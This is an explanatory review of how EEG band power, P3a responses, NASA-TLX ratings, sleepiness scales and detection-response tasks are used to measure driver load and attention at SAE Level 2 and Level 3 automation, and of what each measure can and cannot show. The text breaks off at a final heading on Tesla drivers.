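# Driver cognitive load and attention at SAE Level 2 and Level 3: what EEG studies in real vehicles measure

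## What must the driver do at Level 2 and at Level 3?

In driving automation, hardware and software do part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. Car makers, regulators and researchers describe it with a six-level scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (automated driving wherever a human could drive). The engineering association SAE International first issued the scale in 2014 as J3016. At Level 2, partial automation, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must constantly watch the road and the system and step in when necessary, without waiting for a signal. At Level 3, conditional automation, the car does all the driving under set conditions, and the driver need not watch but must take over when the car requests it.

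Level 2 and Level 3 can look the same to a passenger, since in both cases someone sits behind a steering wheel that turns by itself. To study how much the levels differ psychologically for the driver, researchers have asked drivers to rate their own effort, timed their reactions, and used electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. These measurements mean little unless it is clear what the driver has to do at each level.

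### The duties under SAE J3016

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) divides the driving task into six parts: steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres, and making the car noticeable with lights and signals. Choosing where and when to travel is not part of the task. In manual driving, the driver does all six parts. This is still true with lane keeping assistance and automatic emergency braking, because these systems act only for a moment.

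At Level 2, the car controls the steering and speed. It can recognise and respond to only some events on the road, so the driver must handle the rest. The driver also decides when it is appropriate to switch the system on, supervises it, and takes over all of the driving immediately whenever necessary. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a plain-language chart of the levels, explains that you are driving when a Level 2 feature is on, even if your feet are off the pedals.

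At Level 3 the system monitors the road as well as steering the car. While it is on, SAE International calls the person behind the wheel a "fallback-ready user" rather than a driver, though most researchers still say "driver". This person doesn't have to supervise the system, but must be fit to drive and "receptive", meaning able to turn attention reliably to a stimulus when one comes. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) illustrates the difference between receptivity and monitoring with a fire alarm, which people notice when it rings even if they weren't watching it. In a Level 3 car, the equivalent of the alarm is the takeover request, which SAE International calls a "request to intervene". The driver must also respond to an obvious mechanical failure, even without a request.

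The levels define the driver's role regardless of how people actually behave, so a driver who reads a phone at Level 2 still has the role of driver and is neglecting it. The level applies to the feature in use at a given moment, so a driver can go from manual driving to Level 3 and back within one trip. The current revision, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), has new short descriptions of the levels, with a warning that they are not the definitions. In these descriptions, the driver still supervises continually at Level 2 and, at Level 3, drives after an alert or an evident malfunction.

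### A car drifts out of its lane

Suppose a brake sticks slightly and the car begins to pull to the left. In manual driving, the driver sees the lane line approach or feels the tug at the wheel, and corrects. There is no warning, but the driver hardly needs one, because they are already steering and making small adjustments like this.

In one of SAE International's examples for Level 2, a faulty brake caliper pulls the car to the left in stop-and-go traffic. The driver observes that the car is leaving its lane and either corrects its path or switches the system off. The driver has the same duty to notice and act as in manual driving, but may not have steered for half an hour. The driver also cannot count on a warning before the system disengages. In another of SAE International's examples, a Level 1 steering feature loses a camera and can no longer find the lane markings. The malfunction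 message appears at the same moment as the feature disengages, so the driver gets no advance notice. A Level 2 feature could fail in the same way.

At Level 3, the system must detect and correct the drift. The driver needs to act only when the system reaches a limit. If the lane lines fade for a short stretch, a Level 3 system may continue by using a digital map or following the car ahead. If they stay hidden for longer, it issues a takeover request. The 2018 edition requires enough time for a typical person to respond appropriately but doesn't specify a number of seconds. ISO's edition of the same text, in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, adds that the system can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. The vehicle may have a last-resort function that stops it in its path if the driver fails to respond for a prolonged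 period.

There is an exception. If a front tyre bursts and the car lurches to the left, the Level 3 driver is supposed to feel it and steer for the shoulder, even without a request to take over. This is awkward because a driver absorbed in a film still has to notice that the car is moving wrongly.

So the Level 2 driver has to notice the problem, while the Level 3 driver mostly has to respond to a signal about it. These tasks make different mental demands, and the terms for those demands need to be used carefully.

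### Load, attention, vigilance, underload and passive fatigue

Cognitive load is the share of a person's limited mental resources that a task uses. Joining a crowded motorway in heavy rain uses far more of them than following one car along an empty road. "Mental workload" means the same thing in many papers.

Attention determines what those resources go to. *From Driver to Supervisor* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes bottom-up from top-down attention. Bottom-up attention is drawn by a stimulus whether the driver wishes it or not, as when the brake lights of the car in front come on. Top-down attention follows the driver's goals, as when a driver looks out for road signs because they matter. Drivers under the same load can attend to different things. On a quiet road, where load is light, one driver may be checking the mirrors while another is thinking about an argument from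 that morning.

Vigilance is sustained attention, especially to something that rarely changes. A Level 2 driver's vigilance may decline during a trip, so that they watch the system closely for the first five minutes but hardly at all after forty, even though the road is the same and the system has worked correctly. This decline would go unnoticed unless the system failed after the driver's attention had dropped.

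Low load is often harmless. A driver waiting at a red light has little to do and usually moves off without trouble. "Underload" means load so low that attention and readiness to act suffer, as when a driver who has had nothing to do for miles reacts late to a lorry pulling out.

Passive fatigue is tiredness from having too little to do. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* (Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues, 2023) attributes it to under-arousal and boredom. It differs from the exhaustion caused by too much demand, such as three hours in city traffic, and from the sleepiness caused by too little sleep. It also differs from underload, although the two often occur together. Underload means that the task demands too little of the driver at a given moment, whereas passive fatigue builds up over a drive and may persist after the road becomes busy again.

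### The rival predictions

Intuitively, supervising should be easier than driving, because the driver's hands and feet are idle and the car makes the continual small corrections, which leaves the driver with less to do. If so, cognitive load should fall from manual driving to Level 2, and again at Level 3, where the driver also stops watching the road.

However, an argument from 1983 implies that the driver's load might not fall at all at Level 2 and could even rise. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial processes automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people do both badly, especially when they are out of practice. Figalová and colleagues cite Bainbridge in describing the driver's similar change of role, from operator to supervisor. At Level 2,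 the driver still has to follow the traffic, but must also monitor the system and guess what it is about to do, without the information that comes through the hands when steering.

Underload theory predicts that supervision can be dangerous even when it is easy. Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that a person's attentional capacity shrinks when a task demands little. If so, a driver may feel relaxed and report low load but have less attention available when something happens. This makes a low rating hard to interpret, because it could mean either that the driver has capacity to spare or that their capacity has shrunk.

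The disagreement is greater at Level 3. Not having to supervise could free the driver's attention for a book, the surroundings or a takeover request. It could also let attention lapse, because the driver no longer has a duty to watch. Figalová and colleagues stress that goals help determine where spare capacity goes, so it won't automatically go to the road. A driver who fails to register a car horn may be too busy to hear it or may have stopped listening, and an observer can't tell which.

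By 2023, experiments had not settled how Level 2 and Level 3 automation affect the driver's cognitive load. Figalová and colleagues review real-world studies published between 2016 and 2023. At Level 2, one found lower load than in manual driving, one found no difference and one found higher load. At Level 3, one found no difference and another found higher load. The results may conflict partly because the studies variously used heart rate, EEG and questionnaires, which do not necessarily measure the same component of load. Citing Stapel and colleagues, the review adds that drivers may also underestimate how much effort passive supervision takes. Figalová and colleagues found no earlier experiment that directly compared levels of automation, and ran their own on a test track.

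### What drivers can use in late 2026

Almost every car maker in the world now offers Level 2, Christoph Stiller of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology told the news agency dpa in Pforzheimer Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026). Newer versions let drivers take their hands off the wheel. BMW allows this on selected motorways, and Mercedes-Benz is introducing it at up to 130 km/h. dpa reports that Mercedes will phase it in from the end of 2026 in both Germany and the United States, but DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* gives spring 2027 for the United States. Drivers using these hands-free systems have less to do physically, but they must still watch the road and keep every other duty of Level 2.

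Carmakers have been withdrawing or shelving Level 3 systems in Europe and America. Mercedes brought Drive Pilot to the United States in late 2023, but *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead* (Dnistran, January 2026) reports that the company has dropped it for the time being. The revised S-Class no longer offers Level 3 in Germany either, and BMW dropped its own system with the 7 Series facelift. BMW's research chief, Joachim Post, said in March 2026 that demand was not yet high enough to make Level 3 profitable (S&P Global, 2026). The same source describes an option that cost €6,000 to €7,000, was of limited use and was regularly deactivated. Stellantis had already shelved its programme in 2025.

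Carmakers are still developing Level 3 systems. WardsAuto reports that Mercedes is working on one for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h) and that General Motors plans its first eyes-off system for the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). China is moving in the opposite direction from Germany. Two Level 3 models obtained conditional approval there in 2025, and a mandatory standard due to apply from July 2027 will require Level 3 cars to monitor the driver's ability to take over (蔺, 2026, *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*, Beijing Business Today). Volkswagen has chosen two cars for the Chinese market for its first Level 3 system (Carscoops, 2026, *Volkswagen's Level 3 Debuts On Two Cars The West Will Never See*). For a buyer in Germany or the United States, though, automation in late 2026 almost always means Level 2.

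### Simulator, test track and public road

Researchers can study Level 2 by buying a suitable car and having people drive it to work. There have been few Level 3 cars, and their systems work only in narrow conditions, so researchers may need a prototype and a closed track, or a simulator.

In a simulator, the driver sits in a mock-up of a car in front of a projected road. Experimenters can present every participant with the same lorry at the same bend, and a crash hurts nobody. But because there is no real danger, the driver has little to lose by looking away. Figalová and colleagues list earlier comparisons in which simulator and real-world results differed on driving speed, lane position, eye fixations, heart rate and mental workload. On a test track, the car and its motion are real and the experimenters still control most of what happens, but the driver knows that no stranger will pull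 out of a side road. Public roads add other traffic, weather, roadworks and real boredom. They also make it harder to tell what caused a result, since drivers tend to use automation when the driving is easy.

Findings about fatigue can depend on the setting. Several simulator studies found that automation increased passive fatigue. Cooper and colleagues gave 30 people Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks of commuting on public roads in the United States, asked them to drive without automation one day a week for comparison, and coded video for visible signs of tiredness. They found no significant increase with automation. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that simulator experiments restrict what people ordinarily do to stay awake, such as secondary tasks. Their drivers also chose manual control when driving became demanding, which isn't possible in experiments that fix the mode in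 advance. Video is a coarse measure, and drivers can lose track of the road without looking tired, so automation may still reduce vigilance. But the result shows that a finding from one setting may not hold in another, which matters most when comparing levels studied in different settings. If Level 3 drivers on a closed track seem less attentive than Level 2 drivers on a motorway, the track may be the cause.

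## What can EEG show about a driver's load and attention?

A driver supervising a Level 2 car does very little that a researcher can measure from outside. Steering corrections and lane position give some idea of how well a driver is coping in manual driving, but once the car steers itself, they reflect the automation's performance. Lohani, Payne and Strayer (2019), in *A Review of Psychophysiological Measures to Assess Cognitive States in Real-World Driving*, argue that measures of the brain and body therefore become more important as automation increases.

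A single EEG recording provides two kinds of measure, band power and event-related potentials (ERPs). Band power is the strength of the brain's rhythmic activity at certain frequencies, which researchers usually average over a minute or more. An ERP is the brain's average response to a repeated event, such as a sound.

### What the electrodes pick up

A nerve cell signals with a brief electrical pulse, the action potential. The pulse causes a slower voltage change, the postsynaptic potential, in the cells that receive it. EEG records mostly postsynaptic potentials, which *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis* attributes to their longer duration. An action potential lasts about 0.3 milliseconds, so neighbouring cells are unlikely to produce theirs at exactly the same moment. Postsynaptic potentials last 10 to 20 milliseconds, long enough to overlap and add up.

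The cells must also point the same way, or their electrical fields would cancel out. In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, the pyramidal cells are parallel and at right angles to the surface, so their fields add up. Even so, tens of thousands of them must act together to produce a signal at the scalp, according to *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*.

The amplifier records the difference in voltage between each electrode and a reference electrode. In the test-track experiment that compared manual driving, Level 2 and Level 3, Figalová and colleagues used 32 electrodes and took 1,000 readings a second from each. In the standard names for electrode positions, the first letter gives the region and "z" means the midline. Fz is over the frontal cortex, and Pz is further back, over the parietal cortex.

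EEG can track changes in brain activity within milliseconds, but it locates them poorly. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* puts EEG's spatial resolution at 10 to 20 millimetres, even with many electrodes. A signal recorded at the Fz electrode may therefore come from cortex some distance away. EEG also doesn't show what a driver is thinking about, so planning a lane change could produce much the same trace as planning dinner.

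### From the raw signal to theta and alpha power

A raw EEG trace contains a mix of slow and fast waves. Researchers have to separate the frequencies to measure how much of the signal is alpha (about 8 to 12 Hz) or theta (about 4 to 8 Hz).

Lohani, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable but multi-dimensional cognitive demand in operating partially automated vehicles*, did this for 71 people who drove on public highways, manually and at Level 2. They recorded 2,000 readings a second at Pz and filtered out waves below 0.1 Hz or above 30 Hz. They cut the recording into one-second windows and faded the signal at both ends of each window, because an abrupt cut creates false fast waves. After removing blinks and other disturbances, they applied a Fourier transform to each window and averaged the power between 8 and 12 Hz.

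The Fourier transform compares the signal with sine and cosine waves of each frequency. It multiplies the two point by point and adds up the products. If the signal contains a 10 Hz wave, the products with a matching 10 Hz wave mostly have the same sign and build up to a large sum. With a 17 Hz wave, they cancel out. For a window of N readings x₀, x₁, … and a wave that completes k cycles in the window, the power is proportional to

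[Σ xₙ cos(2πkn/N)]² + [Σ xₙ sin(2πkn/N)]²

Because the calculation uses both a sine and a cosine, the power doesn't depend on where in its cycle the brain wave started. Power grows with the square of the wave's height, so a wave twice as high has four times the power.

A longer window lets the transform separate frequencies more finely. A one-second window gives values 1 Hz apart, so alpha power is the average of the values at 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 Hz. A two-second window gives values 0.5 Hz apart. The result from one window is noisy, so researchers average many to get a much steadier one. In the driving simulator study *Let Complexity Bring Clarity*, Nilsson, Bärgman and colleagues (2022) used two-second windows that overlapped by half, which yields 49 windows from 50 seconds of driving. A two-second lapse of attention would hardly affect the average of those windows.

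Researchers often measure theta at Fz because its increase with mental effort is clearest over the middle of the frontal cortex, and alpha at Pz because it forms a distinct peak in the spectrum that is largest towards the back of the head. However, *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving* (Figalová, Bieg and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper on the same test-track experiment, reports both bands from Fz. Its alpha results are not directly comparable with those of the highway study, which measured alpha at a different part of the head. The edges of the bands also differ by about a hertz between laboratories.

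Band power has a practical advantage in a car because it doesn't depend on frequently repeated events, which are rare in ordinary traffic (Scanlon, Küppers and colleagues, 2025, *Mind the road*).

### How a share can rise while the band stays the same

Absolute power, in microvolts squared, differs between people for reasons unrelated to mental state, such as skull thickness and the quality of the electrode contact. Many researchers therefore use relative power, the power in one band divided by the total power across a wider range. Nilsson and colleagues also used it because their cleaning procedure removed different components from different stretches of the recording, which made absolute power vary between stretches.

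Dividing by total power creates a problem, because anything that changes the total also changes the share. Suppose a driver's total power in manual driving is 20 units and alpha accounts for 3 of them, or 15%. The driver then hands over to the automation and relaxes the jaw and forehead, and muscle-related power falls by 3 units. The total is now 17, so alpha's share rises to 17.6%. Alpha power has not changed, but someone who looked only at the share could conclude that the driver had become more tired.

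Muscle activity could realistically cause such an error. *High-frequency brain activity and muscle artifacts in MEG/EEG* reports that frontal muscles produce signals at around 20 to 30 Hz. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* (2026) reports that muscle activity can be 10 to 200 times larger than the EEG between 20 and 100 Hz. Muscles can affect the recording even when the driver isn't frowning or chewing. In *Interference of tonic muscle activity on the EEG*, Yilmaz, Ungan and colleagues (2014) recorded nine relaxed adults and found that the resting activity of a jaw muscle reached scalp electrodes some distance away.

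Most muscle activity lies above the alpha band. *Managing electromyogram contamination in scalp recordings* (2022) compared ordinary recordings with recordings from paralysed people, which contain no muscle signal. The two differed little in theta and alpha, and began to diverge clearly at about 25 to 35 Hz. Muscle activity therefore affects relative alpha, which is alpha power as a share of total power, mainly by increasing the total. The size of the effect depends on the highest frequency included in that total. Nilsson and colleagues summed the power from 4 to 25 Hz, which leaves out much of the muscle signal. Figalová and colleagues filtered their recordings at 0.5 to 30 Hz, which lets in more of it, as well as slow waves below theta. Cleaning the data reduces muscle contamination but may not remove it.

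Comparing the theta and alpha shares gives a partial check on whether muscle activity explains a change. A fall in muscle power raises both shares in the same proportion, so it can't explain a rise in one and a fall in the other. In the example, if theta was 4 units, its share would rise from 20% to 23.5% when the muscles relaxed.

However, a real increase in alpha alone can produce that pattern. If alpha doubles from 3 to 6 units and everything else stays the same, the total rises from 20 to 23 and theta's share drops from 20% to 17.4%. A researcher might then report both more fatigue, based on alpha, and less load, based on theta, when only alpha had changed.

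In *Power struggles*, Sandre and Troller-Renfree (2026) report a correlation close to zero between absolute and relative theta power in more than 3,000 children aged up to four. Adult EEG is different, so this result may not apply to drivers, but *Quantitative EEG and Cognitive Decline in Parkinson's Disease* describes a similar problem in adults, where relative alpha can change because either alpha or total power has changed. Sandre and Troller-Renfree recommend reporting both absolute and relative power, which would show which of the two had changed.

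### From repeated sounds to the P3a

An event-related potential (ERP) is a narrower measure of the brain's response in the fraction of a second after a particular event. The response to a single sound is too small to see against the ongoing EEG, so researchers play many sounds and average the recordings that follow them. Activity that occurs at the same delay after every sound remains in the average. Other activity is positive after some sounds and negative after others, so it partly cancels out, shrinking roughly with the square root of the number of sounds. If the background varies by 10 microvolts, averaging 100 sounds reduces it to about 1 microvolt, and a response of 2 microvolts becomes visible.

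Researchers identify peaks in the averaged wave by their direction, timing and place on the scalp, and by the conditions that produce them. The P3a is a positive peak over the front of the head, about 300 milliseconds after an unexpected sound. The P3b appears further back and follows events relevant to the person's task, such as a signal they have to respond to.

Researchers produce a P3a with an oddball task, a stream of identical sounds with rare different ones among them. The listener presses a button for the rare sounds in the active version and does nothing in the passive version. On the test track, drivers heard short sounds through headphones, with 1.3 to 1.7 seconds between them. About 71% were the same beep, 14% were a beep of another pitch, and 14% were everyday noises such as laughter, a helicopter or an animal. The experimenters told the drivers that the sounds did not matter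 for their task and that they could ignore them.

For each sound, Figalová and colleagues took the EEG from 200 milliseconds before it began to 800 milliseconds after. They averaged the responses to the novel noises and the responses to the frequent beep, then subtracted the second average from the first to get a difference wave. For example, if the average voltage 350 milliseconds after a sound starts is 3 microvolts for the novel noises and 1.8 for the beeps, the difference wave at that point is 1.2 microvolts. The P3a amplitude in this experiment is the mean of the difference wave over 50 milliseconds around its peak, at Fz and two neighbouring electrodes.

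The subtraction removes what the two responses have in common, including the response to hearing any sound, and leaves the extra response to novelty. This difference can shrink because the driver responds less to the novel noises or more to the ordinary beeps. Figalová and colleagues did not report the amplitudes for the beeps, so readers can't check which happened.

The P3a belongs to a sequence known as involuntary attention switching. If a dog barks in the headphones, the driver's brain registers the sound about 100 to 150 milliseconds later, producing two negative waves. The N1 follows the start of sounds in general, and the mismatch negativity appears when a sound breaks an established pattern, even if the person isn't paying attention to it. The P3a appears between about 250 and 400 milliseconds, while the brain evaluates what the sound is and whether it matters. Once the bark turns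 out to be irrelevant, attention returns to the main task, and another negative wave, the reorienting negativity, follows at about 500 to 600 milliseconds, by which time a car at 50 km/h has travelled about eight metres.

The passive oddball task relies on the idea that attention is limited. The brain can process sounds unrelated to driving only with the resources that driving leaves over. A more demanding drive should therefore leave less for an unexpected sound, such as a bark, and produce a smaller P3a. The driver doesn't have to press anything, so the task adds little to the load it is supposed to measure. But it measures only attention to sounds, so a driver with a small P3a may still be watching the road closely.

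### What higher alpha means

Most bodily measures respond to more than one mental state, so, as Nilsson and colleagues stress, a measure may correlate with cognitive load without being a measure of it. Their simulator experiment also shows that EEG can miss a load that other measures detect. Men drove along a rural road while listening to a series of numbers, and pressed a button when a number matched the one heard one or two places earlier. The harder version of the task raised their heart rate and widened their pupils more than the easier one, but relative alpha and theta did not change significantly with the task.

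Driving researchers have interpreted higher alpha in several ways. Figalová and colleagues, in their paper on fatigue, take it as a sign of tiredness, as do Scanlon and colleagues in their simulator study. Cisler, Greenwood and colleagues (2019), in *Comparing the Relative Strengths of EEG and Low-Cost Physiological Devices*, associate it with lapses of attention, citing experiments in which alpha increased just before people made errors and while drivers' minds wandered. In their own simulator study of 25 people, midline parietal alpha and heart rate variability helped model how quickly participants responded to signals that the automation was failing. In their highway study, Lohani and colleagues took lower alpha as a sign of higher load.

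During an easy automated drive, alpha should rise whether the driver is sleepy, daydreaming, or alert with less to do. A rise in alpha therefore doesn't distinguish between these states, which are very different for safety. An alert driver may well respond promptly to a takeover request, while a sleepy one may not.

It isn't certain that load lowers alpha. *A Systematic Review of Physiological Measures of Mental Workload* (2019) reports that alpha falls as demands increase, but only 59% of the studies that examined it found a significant effect, compared with 75% for theta. In the driving studies that Nilsson and colleagues reviewed, alpha tended to fall when the driving itself became harder, but in several studies it rose when drivers performed a mental task at the wheel.

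Memory research has a similar conflict. *Revealing the Electrophysiological Correlates of Working Memory-Load Effects in Symmetry Span Task* notes that alpha has fallen with load in tasks where people continually update what they remember, and risen in tasks where they only store it. The type of task doesn't fully explain the difference, because results also conflict for the period when people only hold items in mind. *The roles of alpha oscillation in working memory retention* (2019) links greater load to more alpha, whereas *Mapping neural activity during naturalistic visual and memory search* (2026) found less alpha.

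One possible explanation is that alpha reflects where the brain is reducing its processing. During a task, alpha generally increases over sensory areas that the task doesn't need and decreases over those it does. A driver in dense traffic needs vision, so alpha over the visual areas should fall. A driver doing mental arithmetic has some reason to ignore the view, so alpha may rise even though the load is high. *Theta and Alpha Oscillations Reflect Distinct Control and Stabilization Processes* (2026) found that alpha was highest while people were holding items in memory. This fits the explanation, but the study could not rule out others, such as attention directed inwards. Under either explanation, a Level 3 driver with high alpha could be thinking hard about something other than the road.

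### Theta in effort and in drowsiness

The test-track paper on fatigue by Figalová and colleagues and the simulator study by Scanlon and colleagues both measured theta (4–8 Hz) at Fz. Figalová and colleagues interpreted an increase in theta as higher mental workload, while Scanlon and colleagues interpreted it as mental fatigue. Plenty of earlier research supports each interpretation.

Snipes, Krugliakova and colleagues (2022), in *The Theta Paradox*, tested how memory load and sleep loss affect theta in the same 18 young adults. In the laboratory, participants memorised one, three or six unfamiliar symbols and held them in mind for a few seconds. When they were rested, theta over the front of the head was higher with three symbols than with one. Six symbols produced no further increase, perhaps because the task was so hard that people stopped trying on some trials. The participants later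 repeated the test after four hours of sleep and about 20 hours awake. Lack of sleep raised theta in every brain area where memory load had raised it, and in many others.

When participants were sleep-deprived, theta rose most in the easiest trials, so it no longer differed between trials with one symbol and trials with three. Most participants did the sessions in the same order, so repetition may have contributed. But if the result holds for driving, theta would be least useful for measuring load when the driver is tired, which is when researchers studying long automated drives most need to measure it.

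Finer measurement might separate the two. An exploratory analysis in *Assessing the effects of an 8-week mindfulness training program on neural oscillations* (2024) found that theta was slower during lapses of attention (about 4 Hz) than during focused meditation (about 6 Hz), and lay further back on the head. Averaging activity from 4 to 8 Hz at a single electrode hides these differences. *The Caffeinated Brain Part 3* (2026) relates caffeine's effect on theta to sleep pressure and drowsiness, so coffee before a drive could also alter the measure even if the driving task stayed the same.

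Theta may also fail to rise with load. In *Neurophysiological Basis of Emotional Face Perception and Working Memory Load* (2025), which recorded brain activity magnetically, a harder memory task slowed people's reactions and lowered alpha at the back of the head but did not raise frontal theta.

Considering theta and alpha together helps somewhat in distinguishing high workload from sleepiness. Lohani and colleagues associate high workload with more theta and less alpha, whereas sleepiness tends to increase both. But Nilsson and colleagues cite driving studies in which mental tasks also increased both, so a driver with high theta and high alpha might be sleepy or doing a mental task.

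### What a small P3a means

If tasks compete for a limited supply of attention, a small P3a means that the main task is using most of that supply. The simulator studies that Figalová and colleagues review fit this interpretation, because the P3a was largest in a stationary car, smaller in automated driving and smallest in manual driving.

Figalová and colleagues doubt that competition for attention fully explains the size of the P3a in a task as undemanding as an ordinary drive. When the main task is easy, there may be enough attention left for the sounds that small changes in load make no difference to the P3a. They suggest that the driver's goals could determine its size instead. They cite a 2009 experiment by Cahn and Polich, in which experienced meditators had a smaller P3a to distracting sounds during meditation, which Cahn and Polich attributed to reduced reactivity. By analogy, a driver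 whom the car has relieved of steering might react less to outside sounds despite having plenty of attention to spare.

The opposite could happen in manual driving. Outside sounds can matter to someone steering through traffic, who may keep listening for them out of habit even after an experimenter has said that the sounds are irrelevant. Boredom might also increase the P3a, if a driver with nothing to do welcomes the distraction. The argument from goals is plausible, but it could explain a change in either direction after the fact. A stronger test would vary the instructions. If drivers ignore the sounds by choice, telling them that some of the sounds matter should restore the P3a, though it would also make the passive task more like an active one.

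The 2019 review by Lohani and colleagues reports that ERP amplitudes fall with fatigue and declining vigilance as well as under high workload. A small P3a could therefore also come from a drowsy driver.

Repeating the measurements would not resolve these ambiguities. In the 2024 highway study, Lohani and colleagues tested each driver four times, and alpha had a reliability of 0.96 out of 1 at Level 2. People with high alpha on one drive had high alpha on the others, but this could be a lasting personal trait, so it does little to show what alpha measures. In the same drives, alpha, heart rate and reaction times correlated only weakly with one another, although researchers use all of them to measure cognitive demand.

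## What do workload ratings and reaction tests add?

Because EEG measures are ambiguous, researchers also ask drivers how demanding a drive was and how sleepy they feel, and time their responses to a signal. These methods are cheap and work in any car, but they can produce opposite results for the same drive.

### Six ratings and one score

The usual questionnaire for workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). *Development of NASA-TLX (Task Load Index)*, by Hart and Staveland, draws on 16 experiments, ranging from simple mental tasks to simulated flight. People rate a task on six scales, each a line divided into 20 equal intervals, and researchers convert each rating to a score from 0 to 100. The table describes the scales and gives invented ratings for two drives, one in an old van without power steering on a winding road and the other in a Level 2 car that keeps braking on the motorway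 for no apparent reason.

| Scale | What the driver judges | Van, manual | Car, Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | Thinking, deciding, looking, remembering | 40 | 40 |
| Physical demand | Pushing, pulling, turning, controlling | 80 | 20 |
| Temporal demand | Time pressure | 30 | 30 |
| Performance | Success at the task (0 is good, 100 is poor) | 20 | 20 |
| Effort | How hard they had to work, mentally and physically | 50 | 50 |
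| Frustration | Insecurity, irritation, stress, annoyance | 20 | 80 |
| **Average** | | **40** | **40** |

The raw score is the average of the six ratings. It is the same for both drives here, even though one driver needs lighter steering and the other needs better software.

The original method gives more weight to whatever contributed most to the load. The driver looks at all 15 possible pairs of scales, such as effort and frustration, and picks the more important one in each pair. A scale's weight is the number of times the driver picks it, from 0 to 5, and the weights add up to 15:

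weighted score = Σ (weight × rating) / 15

If the driver gives frustration a weight of 5, mental demand 4, effort 3, temporal demand 2, performance 1 and physical demand 0, the van scores 33 and the Level 2 car 53. But in its manual, NASA calls for separate weights when tasks are distinctly different. If the driver weights the van drive separately, with physical demand at 5 and frustration at 0, the van also scores 53 and the difference disappears again.

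Researchers often skip the NASA-TLX weighting step to save time, according to *Investigating the Task Load* (2025). In *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, Hart (2006) found 29 studies that compared the raw and weighted scores. The raw score was more sensitive in some, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in the rest, so Hart suggested that researchers could use either.

People can rate their workload during a task, after part of it or at the end. Waiting until the end is easiest in a moving car. Hart warns that a very different experience just beforehand can affect the ratings, so the same motorway drive may seem easier after rush hour in a city than after an empty country road. Varying the order of the drives between participants helps to balance out this effect.

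The Performance scale runs from good on the left to poor on the right, whereas the others run from low to high. *Tipping the Scales* (Taylor, 2026) found that this reversal contributes to confusion and wrong answers. A driver who means to mark 10 but marks 90 raises their raw score by 13 points.

### The objection to averaging

Bolton, Biltekoff and Humphrey (2023), in *The Mathematical Meaninglessness of the NASA Task Load Index*, object to combining the ratings at all. They tested what arithmetic the ratings support. On an ordinal scale, numbers only give an order, so 60 is more than 40, but the gap between them may not equal the gap between 40 and 20. On an interval scale, equal gaps between numbers represent equal differences in what is being rated. They found that researchers can usually treat each of the six scales as interval when analysing groups, but only as ordinal for an individual.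 They concluded that both the weighted score and the plain average are mathematically meaningless, and recommended analysing the six scales separately.

The invented drives tie at 40 only if a point of frustration adds as much load as a point of physical demand. If it adds twice as much, the Level 2 drive has the higher load. We can't work out the correct weighting from the ratings.

*Controversy in human factors constructs and the explosive use of the NASA-TLX* treats workload as a construct for making predictions rather than a description of something real. The average could be defended on those grounds if it predicted, say, which drivers will make mistakes, whatever the sum means, but someone would still have to show that it does. Analysing the scales separately also has a drawback, because running six tests raises the chance of a false positive. If the scales were independent and automation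 had no effect, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26%. The scales often correlate, so the real risk is smaller.

### Rating sleepiness

The NASA-TLX has no scale for sleepiness. Its developers dropped a fatigue scale from an earlier version because they found it irrelevant to workload. Researchers often measure drivers' sleepiness with the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale (KSS), a single rating from 1 to 9. In its usual form, 1 means extremely alert, 5 means neither alert nor sleepy, and 9 means very sleepy and struggling to stay awake.

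Drivers can give a KSS rating aloud in a few seconds without taking their eyes off the road. However, being asked may rouse a drowsy driver, and drivers can misjudge how sleepy they are. A low rating also doesn't show that the driver is attentive, since someone who is wide awake can be thinking about something else.

### A button press every few seconds

The detection response task (DRT) tests the driver's reactions instead of asking for their opinion. A small motor vibrates against the driver's skin, or a light comes on, and the driver presses a button attached to a finger. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2016), usually cited as ISO 17488, sets out the details. Signals start 3 to 5 seconds apart, and the interval varies randomly so the driver can't anticipate the next one. Each signal stops when the driver responds, or after one second. A press counts as a hit if it comes between 100 milliseconds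 and 2.5 seconds after the signal starts.

Slower responses and more misses indicate higher load because, as with the passive oddball task, a demanding task should leave less attention for the signal.

ISO designed the test for tasks that people add to driving, such as phone calls. The standard does not cover the demands of controlling the car, although it allows researchers to adapt the method for that purpose. Comparing manual driving with Level 2 is such an adaptation, and its results are harder to interpret. Adding a phone call leaves the driving task the same, whereas switching to Level 2 changes what the driver's hands, eyes and mind are doing at the same time. ISO also warns against treating the results as a measure of crash risk. For example, watching a pedestrian for several seconds is dangerous even though it may take little thought.

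Another objection is that the DRT is itself an extra task. Stojmenova and Sodnik (2018), in *Detection-Response Task*, call this the test's biggest disadvantage. In their simulator experiment, people who had to hold a steady speed on a motorway varied their acceleration more when they also had to respond to signals. Their pupils did not widen significantly, so the test may have disturbed their driving without adding much cognitive load. Biondi (2024), in *Adopting Stimulus Detection Tasks for Cognitive Workload Assessment*, reports that other research has found the test adds some cognitive load, though researchers think it interferes only minimally with real-world tasks.

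At Level 2, the DRT might also prevent some of the underload that researchers are trying to detect, because pressing a button every four seconds gives a bored driver something to do.

### Tesla drivers on Dutch motorways

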